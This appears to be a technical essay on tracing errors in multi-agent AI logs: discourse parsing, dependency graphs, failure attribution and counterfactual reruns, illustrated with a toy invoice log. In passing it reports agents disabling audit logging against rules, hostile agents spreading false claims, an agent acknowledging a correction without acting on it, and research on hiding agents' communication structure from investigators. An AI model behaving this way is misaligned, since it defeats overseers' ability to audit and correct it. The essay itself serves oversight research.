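Suppose the first parse of the invoice log is the true one, and a parser makes two mistakes. It attaches "Noted." to m4 and labels m3 a comment instead of a correction. Six of its seven links join the right units, so its link F1 is 6/7, or 86 out of 100. Five also have the right label, so its full F1 is 71. Those scores would be respectable beside the best published ones, but the graph no longer records that somebody corrected the tax rate.

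### The datasets, and how far people agree

Three collections of annotated conversation account for most of the published scores.

STAC contains chat from an online version of the board game *The Settlers of Catan*, in which several players bargain over resources. It has about 1,100 dialogues and 10,700 utterances.

Molweni is larger and comes from the Ubuntu chat that the disentanglement researchers also used. Annotators labelled the structure of its dialogues, as *Molweni* (2020) describes. According to *DADgraph* (2021), a paper on reading comprehension for group chat, Molweni's makers drew 10,000 dialogues at random from those with 8 to 15 utterances, two to nine speakers and no sentence of more than 20 words. That sentence limit would have excluded a long post by an agent. No unit in Molweni has more than one parent.

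The Minecraft Structured Dialogue Corpus (MSDC) has only two speakers, an Architect who gives instructions and a Builder who carries them out. It is useful for studying agents because it records the Builder's actions as units alongside the chat, much as an agent's log might record tool calls.

People find the labels harder than the links. On STAC, annotators agreed on labels with a kappa of 0.58. On DraDDP, Liu and colleagues' dataset of 495 annotated scenes from the first season of the television comedy *Friends*, agreement was 0.91 on links and 0.60 on labels. In one scene, Monica describes a man as somebody from work, and Joey objects that she is going out with him. Some annotators labelled Joey's line a comment and others a contrast. After discussion, they settled on a correction.

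That example matters for oversight because someone investigating the invoice would be searching for the disputed label. Liu and colleagues used an early model to prepare the annotation, and its most frequent error was the reverse, labelling a contrast as a correction.

### General models and trained parsers

Li and Carenini tested general-purpose models on all three datasets. They gave the models no examples and asked for the links of each new utterance in turn. The table compares some of their results with those of parsers trained for the task. The last row shows a 2025 system described below. A dash means no reported score, and the comparison is approximate because the methods differ slightly.

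| System | STAC link / full | Molweni link / full | MSDC link / full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, no reasoning training | 58.8 / 15.4 | 55.7 / 12.9 | 64.6 / 18.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.3 / 38.7 | 56.7 / 22.3 | 69.6 / 34.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, high reasoning effort | 66.0 / 38.8 | 58.4 / 30.2 | 66.4 / 31.9 |
| Llamipa, trained (Thompson and colleagues) | 77.5 / 60.7 | – | 88.3 / 79.5 |
| Trained parser with clarification, 2025 | 82.2 / 69.0 | 88.5 / 66.2 | – |

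Reasoning helps a good deal with labels but much less with links. Even so, GPT-5-mini gave the wrong label to about two in five of the STAC links it placed correctly, compared with roughly one in five for Llamipa.

The *Friends* scenes gave a similar result. General models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached a link F1 of 68 to 78 and a full F1 of 22 to 42. Trained text parsers reached about 85 and 55. In that dataset, 82% of the links join a line to the one just before it, so a program that always chose the previous line would probably beat every general model listed on link F1. Video didn't clearly help. Sound raised full F1 by about a point and a half, but an agent's log has no tone of voice to use.

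These models date from 2024 and 2025, and a newer one comes closer to the trained parsers. Tomisaki and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on Minecraft dialogues translated into Japanese. It scored 0.41 with no examples and 0.72 with four complete annotated dialogues in its prompt, while a trained parser scored 0.79. These scores cover only a subset of the annotated links, so they aren't comparable with the full F1 scores above. On corrections, the examples raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.22 to 0.60, while the trained parser scored 0.75. Both did better on acknowledgements, where GPT-5.5 with examples scored 0.78 and the parser scored 0.86.

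Anyone planning to label an agent log with a general model should first annotate a few conversations from that log and include them in the prompt. Training a parser on someone else's data is risky. On STAC, where several people talk at once and corrections are rare, the English parser that Tomisaki and colleagues trained scored only 0.38 for corrections, though that figure is unreliable because the test set contained just 23 of them.

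### Rewriting an unclear message

Short messages such as "Noted." are hard for any parser. Fan, Li and Zhu (2025) tried to fix this in *Improving Dialogue Discourse Parsing through Discourse-aware Utterance Clarification* by filling in what the speaker left out. In their example, a player writes only "sorry", which could be an apology for stealing a resource or a refusal to trade.

The system first has the parser label the message ten times. If more than half of the labels agree, the system accepts that label. Otherwise, a second model rewrites the message to make its meaning explicit, and the parser labels it again. With this addition, the parser's full F1 rose from 63.2 to 69.0 on STAC and from 62.3 to 66.2 on Molweni.

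In the first version, the rewrites turned 6.2% of the parser's correct answers on STAC into wrong ones. Fan and colleagues then cut this to 1.6% by training the rewriting model on feedback from the parser.

The vote may be more useful to an investigator than the rewrite. A split vote on m5 would be a warning that the text is ambiguous. A rewrite would turn "Noted." into something like "Noted, I'll use 25%", a promise that Biller never made, and quoting it as evidence would be a serious mistake.

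### Which links are hard to find

Overall scores hide large differences between kinds of link. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Identify Conversation Threads for Collaborative Learning Analysis* (Ravi, David and colleagues, 2025) used 12 transcripts of spoken small-group discussions. In some groups, high-school students analysed data, and in others, adults ranked items to save from a sinking ship. Every group included an AI agent.

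OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did very badly when it had to link a whole transcript at once, with a kappa of 0.10 against the human coders. When it saw only ten utterances at a time, together with the links already chosen for the earlier nine, it reached 0.67. On three transcripts a coder also sorted the links by type:

| Kind of utterance | Agreement with human coder (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Brief reaction ("yeah", "uh-huh") | 0.96 |
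| Explicitly connected ("because", "but") | 0.94 |
| Answer to a question or offer | 0.90 |
| Connected without an explicit marker | 0.83 |
| Summary of what the group agreed | 0.69 |
| Speaker resuming their own earlier point | 0.43 |
| Change of topic | 0.26 |

The model has difficulty recognizing when a speaker resumes a point, because someone else has often said "yeah" in the middle. It has to link the new words to what the same speaker said before the interruption. Agents on a shared board similarly resume a point when they post the next part of a report after other agents have reacted to the first.

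The students' AI partner, Oscar, sometimes answered an idea that the group had left several turns earlier. The coders noticed that these late replies blurred the boundaries between threads, and whether they could still trace a thread often depended on how the students reacted. Oscar caused no noticeable difficulty when it answered sensibly and on time. Ravi and colleagues didn't measure the effect of late replies separately, but it could be larger on a board of agents, where every participant may be slow, than in a group with one slow agent and two or three people.

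The three coders reached an agreement of 0.89 on their last shared transcript, after several rounds of discussion and with a detailed guidebook. When two earlier utterances are equally plausible parents, the guidebook requires coders to pick the nearer one. In the invoice log, this rule would always attach "Noted." to m4. The coders would agree perfectly because they followed the same rule, even if none of them knew what Biller meant. High agreement is therefore weaker evidence that the links are correct when the doubtful cases are the important ones.

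Even imperfect links can help a model label messages. Ravi and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to find utterances that invite others to respond. Its kappa was only 0.05 when it was given a whole transcript, but 0.63 when model-generated links were added to the transcript. Much of that gain probably came from making a long text manageable, since the links raised kappa only from 0.60 to 0.64 when the model was given ten-utterance windows.

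### Whom a message is for

Addressee recognition is the task of deciding who a message is meant for, which is separate from deciding what it answers. The first message in the invoice log is meant for Prices and Tax but doesn't answer an earlier message. Law's correction answers Tax, but its most important reader is Biller, who is about to charge the tax. If Law was addressing Biller, Biller's silence about the correction on the second reading looks worse.

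A name in a message is a useful clue to whom the agent is addressing, but a less reliable clue to which message it is answering. Ravi and colleagues warn coders in their guidebook that addressing somebody by name isn't the same as answering that person's last utterance. An agent that writes "Biller, the rate is 25%" may be responding to another agent, Tax. The delivery records of a group chat don't show who is responding to whom either, because the system sends every message to everybody.

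The two tasks can still support each other. Fan and colleagues compare their parser with others, including one from 2023 that learned addressee recognition alongside discourse parsing. Its link F1 of 85.3 on Molweni was the best of the seven conventional parsers in the comparison, but on STAC it did no better than the others. Link F1 gives no credit for naming the right addressee, so an investigator can't use it to judge how often a parser would identify the agent that a request was meant for.

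### Words and actions

A label describes what a message appears to do. An acknowledgement is defined as showing that the speaker accepted or achieved what the other speaker wanted, but a parser can judge this only from the wording. An agent that writes "Understood, thank you for the correction" and changes nothing will get the same label as one that writes this and redoes its work. The label would be correct in both cases, since the annotators would choose it too.

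Actions are better evidence than acknowledgements, if the log contains them. In one Minecraft game, the Architect asks for a brick on the edge to be removed, and the Builder removes one at the corner. The Architect writes "Edge, rather than corner." Without replying, the Builder puts the corner brick back and removes another. The annotators marked this as a result of the Architect's words and a correction of the earlier move. In the invoice log, the equivalent would be a new invoice for £500, with or without a "Noted." before it. An overseer who counted only acknowledgements would miss the Builder's compliance and would credit Biller for writing "Noted." whether or not it issued the new invoice. When an agent uses a figure that another agent posted without saying so, a parser given only the messages may have no reply to label.

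## Working out which earlier step an agent used

In the invoice log, neither parse in the previous section links m2 ("20%.") to m6 ("Invoice sent for £480."). A perfect parser wouldn't link them either, because Biller's message doesn't respond to Tax's. But the £480 figure shows that Biller almost certainly used the rate from m2. An overseer who followed the parse back from the wrong invoice would reach Prices and then Planner, neither of which made a mistake, and would miss Tax, which gave the old rate.

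Agents often reuse earlier material without saying so. One agent may save a file that another opens an hour later, and an assumption in the first message can shape a whole run even if no one mentions it again. A step can also draw on several earlier ones, as when an agent writes a summary from three searches.

### What a dependency graph contains

A dependency graph records use instead of reply. Its nodes $V$ are the steps of a run, and a link in $E$ runs from step $i$ to a later step $j$ if $j$ used the output of $i$:

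$$G = (V, E), \qquad (i, j) \in E \;\Rightarrow\; i < j.$$

Links only run forward in time, so the graph has no loops. To find where a bad result came from, a reader starts at the result and follows the links backwards. From m6, the links lead back to m4 and m2, and both of those lead back to m1.

The space of possible graphs is much larger than the 720 sets of reply links that seven messages allow when each reply has one parent. A step can use any number of earlier steps, so each pair of steps may or may not have a link, which gives

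$$2^{\,n(n-1)/2}$$

possible graphs. For seven messages that is $2^{21}$, or about 2.1 million.

### Rules for adding a link

Building such a graph requires a rule for what counts as using an earlier step. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026), a system for failure attribution, gives a language model three rules to apply to a log. The last column shows what the rules would add to the invoice log.

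| Rule | Add a link from an earlier step to a later one if | Invoice log |
|---|---|---|
| Content | the later step keeps, combines, refers to or derives from something concrete in the earlier one, such as data, code, an assumption or a conclusion | m2 → m6, m4 → m6 |
| Goal or context | the earlier step set the task, role or constraint that the later step works under | m1 → m2, m1 → m4 |
| Feedback | the later step responds to, evaluates or revises the earlier one | m2 → m3, m6 → m7 |

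A pair that satisfies two rules still gets only one link. Law's m3, for example, both refers to Tax's rate and corrects it. The rules don't help with "Noted." (m5), which is as ambiguous here as it was for the parsers.

The goal rule is hard to apply when an agent ignores the goal. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a failed run in which a coordinating agent listed the task's constraints at step 14 and a web-browsing agent overlooked them at step 16. Two careful annotators could disagree about whether to link step 16 to step 14, because the constraints applied to step 16 but the agent didn't use them.

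*Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower rule. It links two steps only if the earlier one supplied something concrete, such as a number, a name or a web address, that the later one used on the way to the final answer. Remarking that an earlier search was unhelpful doesn't count. The paper uses the resulting graph to shorten transcripts for training, by deleting steps whose output no later step used.

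Applied to the invoice log, that procedure would delete Law's correction, because nobody used it. This makes sense for the procedure's purpose, but an investigator would lose the most important message in the log. An investigator needs both the dependency links, which show how the wrong rate got into the invoice, and the reply link from m2 to m3, which shows that someone had objected to that rate.

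Whether a link is correct therefore depends on the rule. The link from m2 to m3 is correct under Jiang and colleagues' feedback rule but wrong under the narrower one, so accuracy figures from papers that use different rules aren't comparable.

### Three ways to build the graph

*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) compares three builders. Each starts from the task and a log that records the agent and text of every step.

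The simplest method is a fixed program that merges consecutive steps by the same agent into one node, copies their text unchanged, and joins the nodes in order. On the invoice log, it would merge Biller's m5 and m6 and output a row of six nodes. The program can't add content that isn't in the log, but its links show only the order of the nodes. It would join m4 to the invoice correctly, but only by chance. It would also wrongly join m3 to m4 and omit the link from m2 to the invoice.

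The second builder keeps those nodes and passes the whole log through a language model once. For each node, the model writes a summary and records what the agent received, what it produced, and whether the agent wrote that output itself or passed it on. The model then links two nodes wherever the later one reused the earlier one's work in a way connected to the failure, and notes what the later node inherited and what went wrong as a result.

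In one run, the agents were supposed to answer a question about sending a DVD to Colombia, but the opening step restated the task as debugging an "unknown language json" error. A second agent then made up a bug to explain the error, and another declared the problem solved. The model's graph links the opening step directly to that final verdict, which is the connection a reader would want.

This builder leaves out reuse unrelated to the failure, so its graph is an incomplete record of who used what. It also has to explain the failure while it draws the links. If the explanation is wrong, the links will presumably still support it, and a reader may mistake them for independent evidence.

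The third builder is an agent. It starts with an empty graph and has tools to read one step or a range of steps, search the log, and add, change or delete nodes and links. It decides which steps to merge. When it finishes, a program checks that the graph is connected, has no loops, and has exactly one start and one end, and a language model compares the nodes with the log. The graph can go through up to three rounds of correction.

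One of its graphs covers a run whose task was to count physics articles available in "ps" format. An agent wrote code that looked for the letters "ps" in each article's web address, the code printed 0, and a later step reported 0 as the answer. The graph links the faulty code to the printed 0, and the printed 0 to the answer. It also links the opening step, which had already passed along an earlier result of 0, to the answer.

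The agent's graphs are denser than the single-pass ones, averaging 13.5 links among 9.5 nodes compared with 9.0 links among 7.5. That doesn't make them more accurate, because the counts include links that only record order. Every node must also lead to a single end point, so even Law's ignored correction would have a link leading out of it. A reader has to look for the note about what was inherited before treating a link as a claim about use.

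None of the three builders can determine what each agent read, because their logs contain outputs but not inputs. The builders can therefore link a step to a message that never reached the agent. If a log includes inputs, an investigator can easily remove those links by checking whether the earlier message appears in the later step's input.

### Asking the agents for their sources

*GraphTracer* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2025) collects the links while the agents work, whereas those three methods involve inferring them after the run. The system gives every output an identifier and prompts each agent to state which earlier outputs it is using. A program extracts the identifiers, with a language model's help if the agent didn't follow the format, and adds a link for each one. The resulting graph, called an information dependency graph, has a node for each piece of information that a later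 agent cited and flags pairs of nodes that contradict each other.

In the paper's invented example, an agent retrieves outdated data at step 2, and other agents process it correctly at steps 6, 9 and 13. The error only becomes visible at step 18, when an agent notices that the data conflicts with newer information. Someone reading the log in chronological order might blame step 18, but the links between steps lead back to step 2.

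This method relies on agents to report their own sources, so the graph omits any source that an agent used but didn't cite. Agents can also cite sources they didn't use. Biller might have cited Law's correction because it was the latest statement of the tax rate, but still multiplied by 1.20. The graph would then wrongly show that the invoice depended on the correct rate. The method also doesn't work on an existing log unless the agents happened to cite their sources.

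### A graph with three levels

Wang and colleagues' system, CHIEF, takes the task and a finished log and builds a graph of subtasks, agents and steps. A language model divides the log into subtasks, using worked examples of similar tasks, and checks the division against the log. It then records what each agent observed, thought, did and produced in each subtask.

The model produces the subtask and agent links from one prompt and the step links from another. Subtask links join only consecutive subtasks, and agent links join only agents within the same subtask. Both kinds of link describe how a fault in the earlier node could cause an error in the later one. Step links are more concrete, because the model has to find a piece of data, such as "distance=30", in both the output of one step and the input of another. If a figure from the first subtask reappears in the fourth, only a step link can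 connect the two directly.

A language model writes every part of this, and each part builds on the one before. A bad division into subtasks would put agents in the wrong group and make the links between agents wrong or missing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that "hallucinated edges" may carry through to the final diagnosis. In one of their two test settings, the prompts that create the links also include the correct answer to the task. The answer could help the model spot errors, but an investigator often won't have it.

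### Few papers check the links

None of these four papers reports how often its links are right. Jiang, Bakish, Wang and their colleagues all score whether the final diagnosis has the right agent, step or type of failure. Zhang and colleagues also score the path along which an error spread, but they take the reference paths from graphs built by the same method, so a link that the method always misses would be missing from the reference paths too. Bakish and colleagues give the main reason why link accuracy isn't reported, which is that nobody has annotated a reference set of graphs to compare with.

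Good diagnoses from a graph don't show that most of its links are right. By default, Jiang and colleagues' system just joins each step to the next. When they replaced those links with ones that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had inferred using the three rules, the diagnoses got no better overall, and accuracy in naming the faulty step fell by about six points on coding and mathematics tasks. They suspect that the inferred links were "noisy or overly broad".

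The second result is more direct. Zhao (2026), in *GRADE*, built dependency graphs for six collections of agent runs and used them to predict which runs had failed. Zhao then made counterfeit graphs, in which each step depended on the same number of earlier steps as before but on different ones. If the links mattered to the prediction, the counterfeits should have done worse. They did about as well:

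| Collection | Recovered graph | Counterfeit graph |
|---|---|---|
| tau-bench (database tasks) | 0.665 | 0.654 |
| SWE-Gym (coding) | 0.804 | 0.811 |
| AgentRewardBench (web browsing) | 0.756 | 0.761 |

The numbers are the probability that the model gives a random failed run a higher risk score than a random successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across all six collections, the average difference was practically zero. Two of the four graph measurements the model used can't change under this kind of rewiring, so the test could only partly detect the effect of wrong links. Even so, it shows that a graph with the wrong links can be as useful for prediction as one built from the evidence.

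Zhao also proposes labelling every link by how someone knows about it. An observed link rests on something in the log, such as two steps opening the same file. A declared link comes from extra logging that someone added to record what each step read and wrote. An inferred link rests on an assumption, the crudest being that each step used everything before it. Even observed links are weaker than they sound, because they show shared access to a resource, "not proven reliance". In the tau-bench graphs, a step that changes the database has links from every earlier step that read it, because the log doesn't show which reading mattered. (Proving that a link is causal takes an experiment.)

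### Checking against known links

El Yadouni and Li (2026), in *TraceCompiler*, compared inferred links with known ones. They wanted to turn repeated agent runs into ordinary programs, which requires knowing which tool calls depend on which. Their rule links two calls only if the later one contains a value that could not have come from the user's request, default settings or any call other than the earlier one. If two earlier calls could both have supplied the value, the system marks the link as "suspected" and doesn't rely on it.

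A simplified, fully automatic version of this rule was tested on T1, a collection of generated travel-planning dialogues. The correct plan for each dialogue is written as code, which shows exactly which result each later call uses. The program found 94.3% of the 15,775 true links, and 92.8% of the links it reported were right. Its F1 score was about 0.94, compared with 0.71 for linking each call to the one just before it. A language model that followed the full instructions without seeing the answers scored 0.992 on 250 of the links.

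These are the best figures available, but they come from conditions that suit the method. The dialogues are built from templates, and the tested portion contains the least varied of them. Values in the calls are in labelled slots, so a program can compare them exactly. A second test, on login tokens in simulated apps, gave a precision of 0.993. El Yadouni and Li describe it as only a self-consistency check, because the procedure that restored the tokens to the logs worked much like the rule they were testing.

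Messages between agents are harder to trace. The number 480 appears nowhere in the invoice log before m6, so matching values would find no source for the invoice. A program could find by simple arithmetic that 400 × 1.20 fits, but in a log with thousands of numbers, many other combinations would fit too. Assumptions and plans contain no values to match. For a board of agents, 93% accuracy is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

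Agreement between models is a weaker check. Chen, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 draw their links, then asked two other models to annotate the same kind of data. The other models agreed with GPT-5.4 on which steps to keep at F1 scores of 0.865 and 0.727. But two models can keep the same steps for different reasons, or make the same mistakes.

### Recovering who could send to whom

The system's communication structure, meaning which agents can receive messages from which, is easier to reconstruct than individual dependencies. A correct map of this structure would rule out many possible dependencies, since an agent can't directly use a message it couldn't have received.

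Cheung, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion*, mainly study how to hide the communication structure of a group of agents, but they also measured how well it can be inferred from the agents' messages when nobody has tried to disguise it. They ran groups arranged as a chain, a tree or a star on questions in general knowledge, arithmetic and science. GPT-5.4 was given the messages in order and judged which agents had a channel to which others, with an F1 score of just over 0.62. A specialised method called CIA, which compares the meanings of the agents' outputs, scored over 0.87, but this is its "oracle" performance, a best case that an investigator can't count on reaching.

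Both methods look better on graph similarity, a measure of how many changes would turn the recovered map into the true one. GPT-5.4 scored over 0.82 and CIA over 0.94. But this measure doesn't depend on which agent is which, so a map with the right shape but the wrong agent at the centre would get a perfect score. An overseer who relied on that map would question the wrong agent.

Models can also identify the general type of structure fairly well. In *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026), GPT-5.4 classified 798 of 851 ordinary runs correctly, or 93.8%. Some of that accuracy probably came from recognising the framework that had produced the run. On runs that controlled for such clues, it got 312 of 408 right, or 76.5%, where guessing would get 25%. It did worst, at 56.9%, on shared message pools such as group chats and shared boards, where an investigator most needs the help.

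Some of the model's errors on the ordinary runs are debatable. ChatDev, a system that simulates a software company, is designed as a chain of agents, but the model sometimes classified it as centralised when the first agent had coordinated the others more than intended. These classifications count as errors on the benchmark, but they may match what the agents did.

### Why long chains are fragile

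To trace an error back through several agents, an investigator has to follow several links in a row. Suppose each link is right with probability 0.8, and the errors are independent. The chance that a chain of five links is entirely right is

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33,$$

or about one in three.

| Chance that each link is right | All 5 links right | All 10 links right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% |
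| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% |

The chance that all five links in a chain produced by a program are real depends on precision, and is about 69% with El Yadouni and Li's figure of 92.8%. The chance that the graph contains every link of a real five-link chain depends on recall, and is about 75% with their figure of 94.3%.

Errors in real logs are rarely independent. Some logs are easy throughout, because agents quote exact figures and name their sources, and others are hard throughout. Suppose that a link is right 99% of the time in half of all logs and 61% of the time in the other half. The average is still 80%, but about 52% of five-link chains are entirely right, compared with 33% if errors were independent. Nearly all of these correct chains are in the easy logs. In a hard log, only about 8% of chains are entirely right, and an investigator may not know which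 kind of log they have.

A model that misunderstands the failure at the start can also draw several wrong links that fit together, so a coherent chain is weak evidence that its links are correct. A second model's approval is weaker evidence than an independent check would be if both models tend to misread the same passages. In Bakish and colleagues' system, the same underlying model builds the graph and criticises it.

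Links within a chain also differ in difficulty, which lowers the chance of getting the whole chain right even if errors are independent. If four links are right 95% of the time and the fifth only 20% of the time, the average is again 80%, but the whole chain is right only 16% of the time. In the invoice log, the links from m1 to m2 and from m6 to m7 are easy. The link from m2 to m6 is difficult because Biller used a number without mentioning it, and the case against Tax depends on that link. An investigator with an hour to spare should spend it on that link rather than check every link equally.

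A conclusion can be right even if a link in the middle is wrong, because information can reach a result by more than one route. A reader might correctly trace an error to step 2 but be wrong about whether it passed through step 9 or step 11. That may be enough to fix the source, but not to tell whether the agent at step 9 should have caught the error.

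## Testing whether a message changed what happened

In the invoice log, the only evidence that Biller took the 20% rate from Tax's m2 is that the figures match. But 20% is also the standard rate of value-added tax in Britain, which a language model could probably supply without being told. Biller might have charged it even if Tax had written nothing. In that case, it would be a mistake to infer influence from the match, because Tax's message would have made no difference.

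We can test whether m2 changed what Biller charged by running Biller again without m2 and comparing the charges. Reading the log more closely can't settle this, because the text would be the same whether or not m2 had an effect.

### The counterfactual rerun

In a counterfactual rerun, an investigator restores the system to its state just before a message m, removes or replaces m, and lets the agents continue. The investigator then compares the results with those of reruns that keep m. Models can answer the same input differently each time, so both versions have to run many times. The effect of m on an outcome, such as an invoice for £480, is the difference between two probabilities:

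$$\text{effect}(m) = P(\text{outcome} \mid m \text{ kept}) - P(\text{outcome} \mid m \text{ removed}).$$

Suppose Biller invoices £480 in 46 of 50 reruns with m2 and in 30 of 50 without it. The estimated effect is 0.92 − 0.60 = 0.32, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.92 \times 0.08}{50} + \frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{50}} \approx 0.08.$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.48, so m2 almost certainly made the wrong invoice more likely. But Biller would have made the same mistake more than half the time without it. With only ten reruns of each kind, and counts of nine and six, the interval would run from about −0.06 to 0.66, and the investigator couldn't rule out that m2 had no effect.

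The answer also depends on which agents the investigator reruns. If the whole group continues without m2, Law has no rate to correct and may never mention 25%, so Biller could fall back on 20% anyway. If the investigator deletes m2 only from Biller's input and keeps the other messages unchanged, Biller still reads "That rate rose to 25% on 1 March" and may well charge £500. The first test measures all the effects of m2, and the second measures only its direct effect on Biller. Both are legitimate, but they could give very different numbers.

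Chidichimo (2026), in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, uses the second version, deleting messages from the deciding agent's input and sampling its decision again. In one of the tests, agents running a simulated software deployment sometimes switched off audit logging against the rules. Another agent's message directly supported the decision in 74% of the violations analysed. The figure rose to 95% after Chidichimo also traced which messages had led to the deciding agent's own earlier replies. So an agent can pass on another's influence to itself, through something it wrote earlier. (The tracing measured how likely those replies were without the earlier messages, and did not rerun the whole chain.)

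### What a rerun needs

The first requirement is a saved state. Shah explains in *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) that this means everything the agent based its decision on, including its system prompt, tool descriptions and full message history. A log that stores only outputs isn't enough. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), a study of agents playing a social-deduction game, saves the state of the game at the start of each game day. Its edited and unedited replays use the same stored model responses up to the first edited speech, so they can't differ before that point.

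The rerun also needs the same model and settings, but the developer may have changed or withdrawn the model since. In a meeting-scheduling simulation that supplied some of Chidichimo's data, hostile agents falsely claimed that a participant was travelling all week. Chidichimo used the original models to repeat the question to agents that had believed the claim. Given the complete conversation, they gave the false answer only 58% of the time. GPT-5.4 mini, whose original reasoning setting was unavailable, never gave it in any of its seven cases. If a rerun with every message doesn't reproduce the event, a rerun with one message removed can't explain why the event happened.

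Finally, the tools need harmless substitutes, because rerunning Biller a hundred times with a working email account would send the customer a hundred invoices. Shah's demonstrations leave out tools with real side effects and use imitation tools that return reproducible results.

Recorded results can be reused only while the agent makes the same calls as before. If Biller looks up the tax rate online when m2 is missing, the log contains no result to give it. A live search would return today's page, which may differ from what Biller would have found at the time. If it does, the measured effect would combine the effect of removing m2 with the effect of the changed page.

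### Random output

Setting a model's temperature to 0 makes it pick the most probable next word, but Shah notes that the output of hosted models still varies between reruns because of rounding and the way providers batch requests. A local model that handled one request at a time, with a fixed random seed, did replay exactly.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested whether editing a message has the same effect each time. They took conversations in which a model had done worse when given a task piece by piece than when given it all at once. They replaced one of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged." and let it continue. For 60 of these conversations, they took the edit with the largest apparent effect and ran it twice more at temperature 0. Only 43 of the 60 edits gave the same kind of result (better, worse or unchanged) all three times.

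Randomness is especially misleading when an investigator compares an edited rerun with the original failure. A failed run may succeed the second time by luck, and the investigator may then wrongly credit the edit. Li, Li and colleagues' edits raised scores by an average of 0.148, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with the recorded results. On a smaller set of 40 conversations, they also reran the model without the edit, and the edited reruns scored 0.085 higher than the unedited ones. Luck may not explain the whole difference between these two gains, because the sets of conversations differ. But investigators still need to rerun the version with the original message instead of relying on its recorded result.

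Shah's system has the agent make one decision again, rather than removing a message, and compares the results with the original run. This creates a related problem, because every later decision also changes, so an irrelevant early step can seem to matter. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which deciding again still makes a clear difference. This is not the same as the decisive error, which is the earliest error whose correction would have saved the run. Comparing reruns that include a message with reruns that omit it avoids the problem, since later decisions vary in both.

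### Deleting a message or replacing it

Deleting m2 removes the 20% figure, but it also leaves Planner's request unanswered and "That rate" in m3 with nothing to refer to. Biller might react to the gap rather than to the missing figure. Replacing m2 with a neutral message such as "Acknowledged." keeps Tax's turn in place and removes only its content, though that is also a little odd as a reply to a request for a tax rate.

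A neutral message is usually shorter than the original, and the difference in length could itself affect the model. Li, Li and colleagues checked this by replacing all of a model's earlier replies, using either a single "Acknowledged." for each or enough repetitions to match the original length. The average gain over the recorded scores was 0.069 with the single word and 0.068 with the repetitions.

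Another option is to insert a message from a different case. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) does this for agents that exchange internal numerical representations instead of text. Comparing the real message with no message shows whether the presence of a message matters, and comparing it with another case's message shows whether the content matters. Replacing m2 with "25%." would show whether a correct answer from Tax would have prevented the error.

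Editing parts of a message can show which part influenced the recipient. In 487 cases in a debate experiment from *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), an agent kept its answer after reconsidering alone and after seeing only its peers' answers, but adopted a peer's answer once it saw the reasoning. A test that removed only the stated answers would have missed the influence of the reasoning.

Deletion can also exaggerate the importance of messages that the system can't work without. Deleting m1 might mean that no invoice is produced, but that wouldn't make Planner the source of the wrong tax rate. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with whole agents. When an orchestrator directed the group, removing agents one by one or in combinations made a few roles look responsible for most of the group's success. Credit was spread much more evenly when every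 role was kept but some agents were given a different model.

### Cost

Running fifty reruns for each of the 70,000 messages and files on the Hugging Face attackers' board would take 3.5 million reruns. Removing one message at a time can also miss a message's effect, since two messages may each have been sufficient alone. Testing every pair would mean removing about 2.4 billion different pairs. A record of exposure would limit the tests to messages that the agent had in its input.

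Chidichimo's method reduces the computation needed for the search by reading the probability that a model assigns to the violation, instead of running the agent each time. This requires access to those probabilities, which is easiest with a model whose weights are public. The method measures how much less probable the violation becomes when a message is removed, and how much more probable it becomes when that message is the only one left. It then tests combinations of up to eight shortlisted messages. For $N$ messages, it needs at most $6N + 258$ evaluations for each decision.

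In 1,670 constructed conversations, the deciding agent broke a rule 93% of the time. Removing the messages that the method selected lowered this to 6%, while removing the same number at random left it at 88%. Longer conversations were harder:

| Messages | Evaluations per decision | Time on one graphics card | Violations, all messages kept | Violations after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 351 | 2.4 minutes | 47% | 3% |
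| 200 | 663 | 8 minutes | 47% | 21% |
| 500 | 1,508 | 43 minutes | 33% | 18% |

Time grows faster than the number of evaluations because each evaluation has more text to read. The last row covers only nine conversations.

### Influence that leaves no trace in the text

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) suggests that agents rarely say when a message has changed their minds, so their statements probably can't replace reruns, even though reruns are expensive. In each of the paper's 4,400 simulated runs, agents discussed one of 55 policy statements in one of five networks copied from Twitter, which had 18 to 42 members. Either one agent argued for the statement or two argued on opposite sides, and the rest could post, comment, repost and like for ten rounds. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

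After each round, a multiple-choice question measured each ordinary agent's view on a seven-point scale. The score used the probability $p_k$ that the model gave to each option,

$$b = \sum_{k=1}^{7} p_k \, \frac{k-1}{6},$$

so 0 means full disagreement and 1 full agreement. With one persuader, 53.4% of the GPT-4o agents moved at least 0.10 towards the statement and ended up on its side. But only 0.18% of ordinary agents' messages stated a reversal, 0.11% a hardened position and 12.4% a softened one. Meanwhile, by the second or third round, 94% of their messages used a type of appeal that a persuader had already used. Echoes of the persuaders were so common that they couldn't show which agents had moved.

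These percentages aren't directly comparable, because one counts agents and the others count messages. If an agent changed its mind once and announced it in one of its 20 messages, only 5% of its messages would contain an announcement. The set-up may also have discouraged announcements, since each agent's instructions described its current view. Even so, 0.18% is very low, and an overseer who looked for changes of mind by searching the text would have missed most of them.

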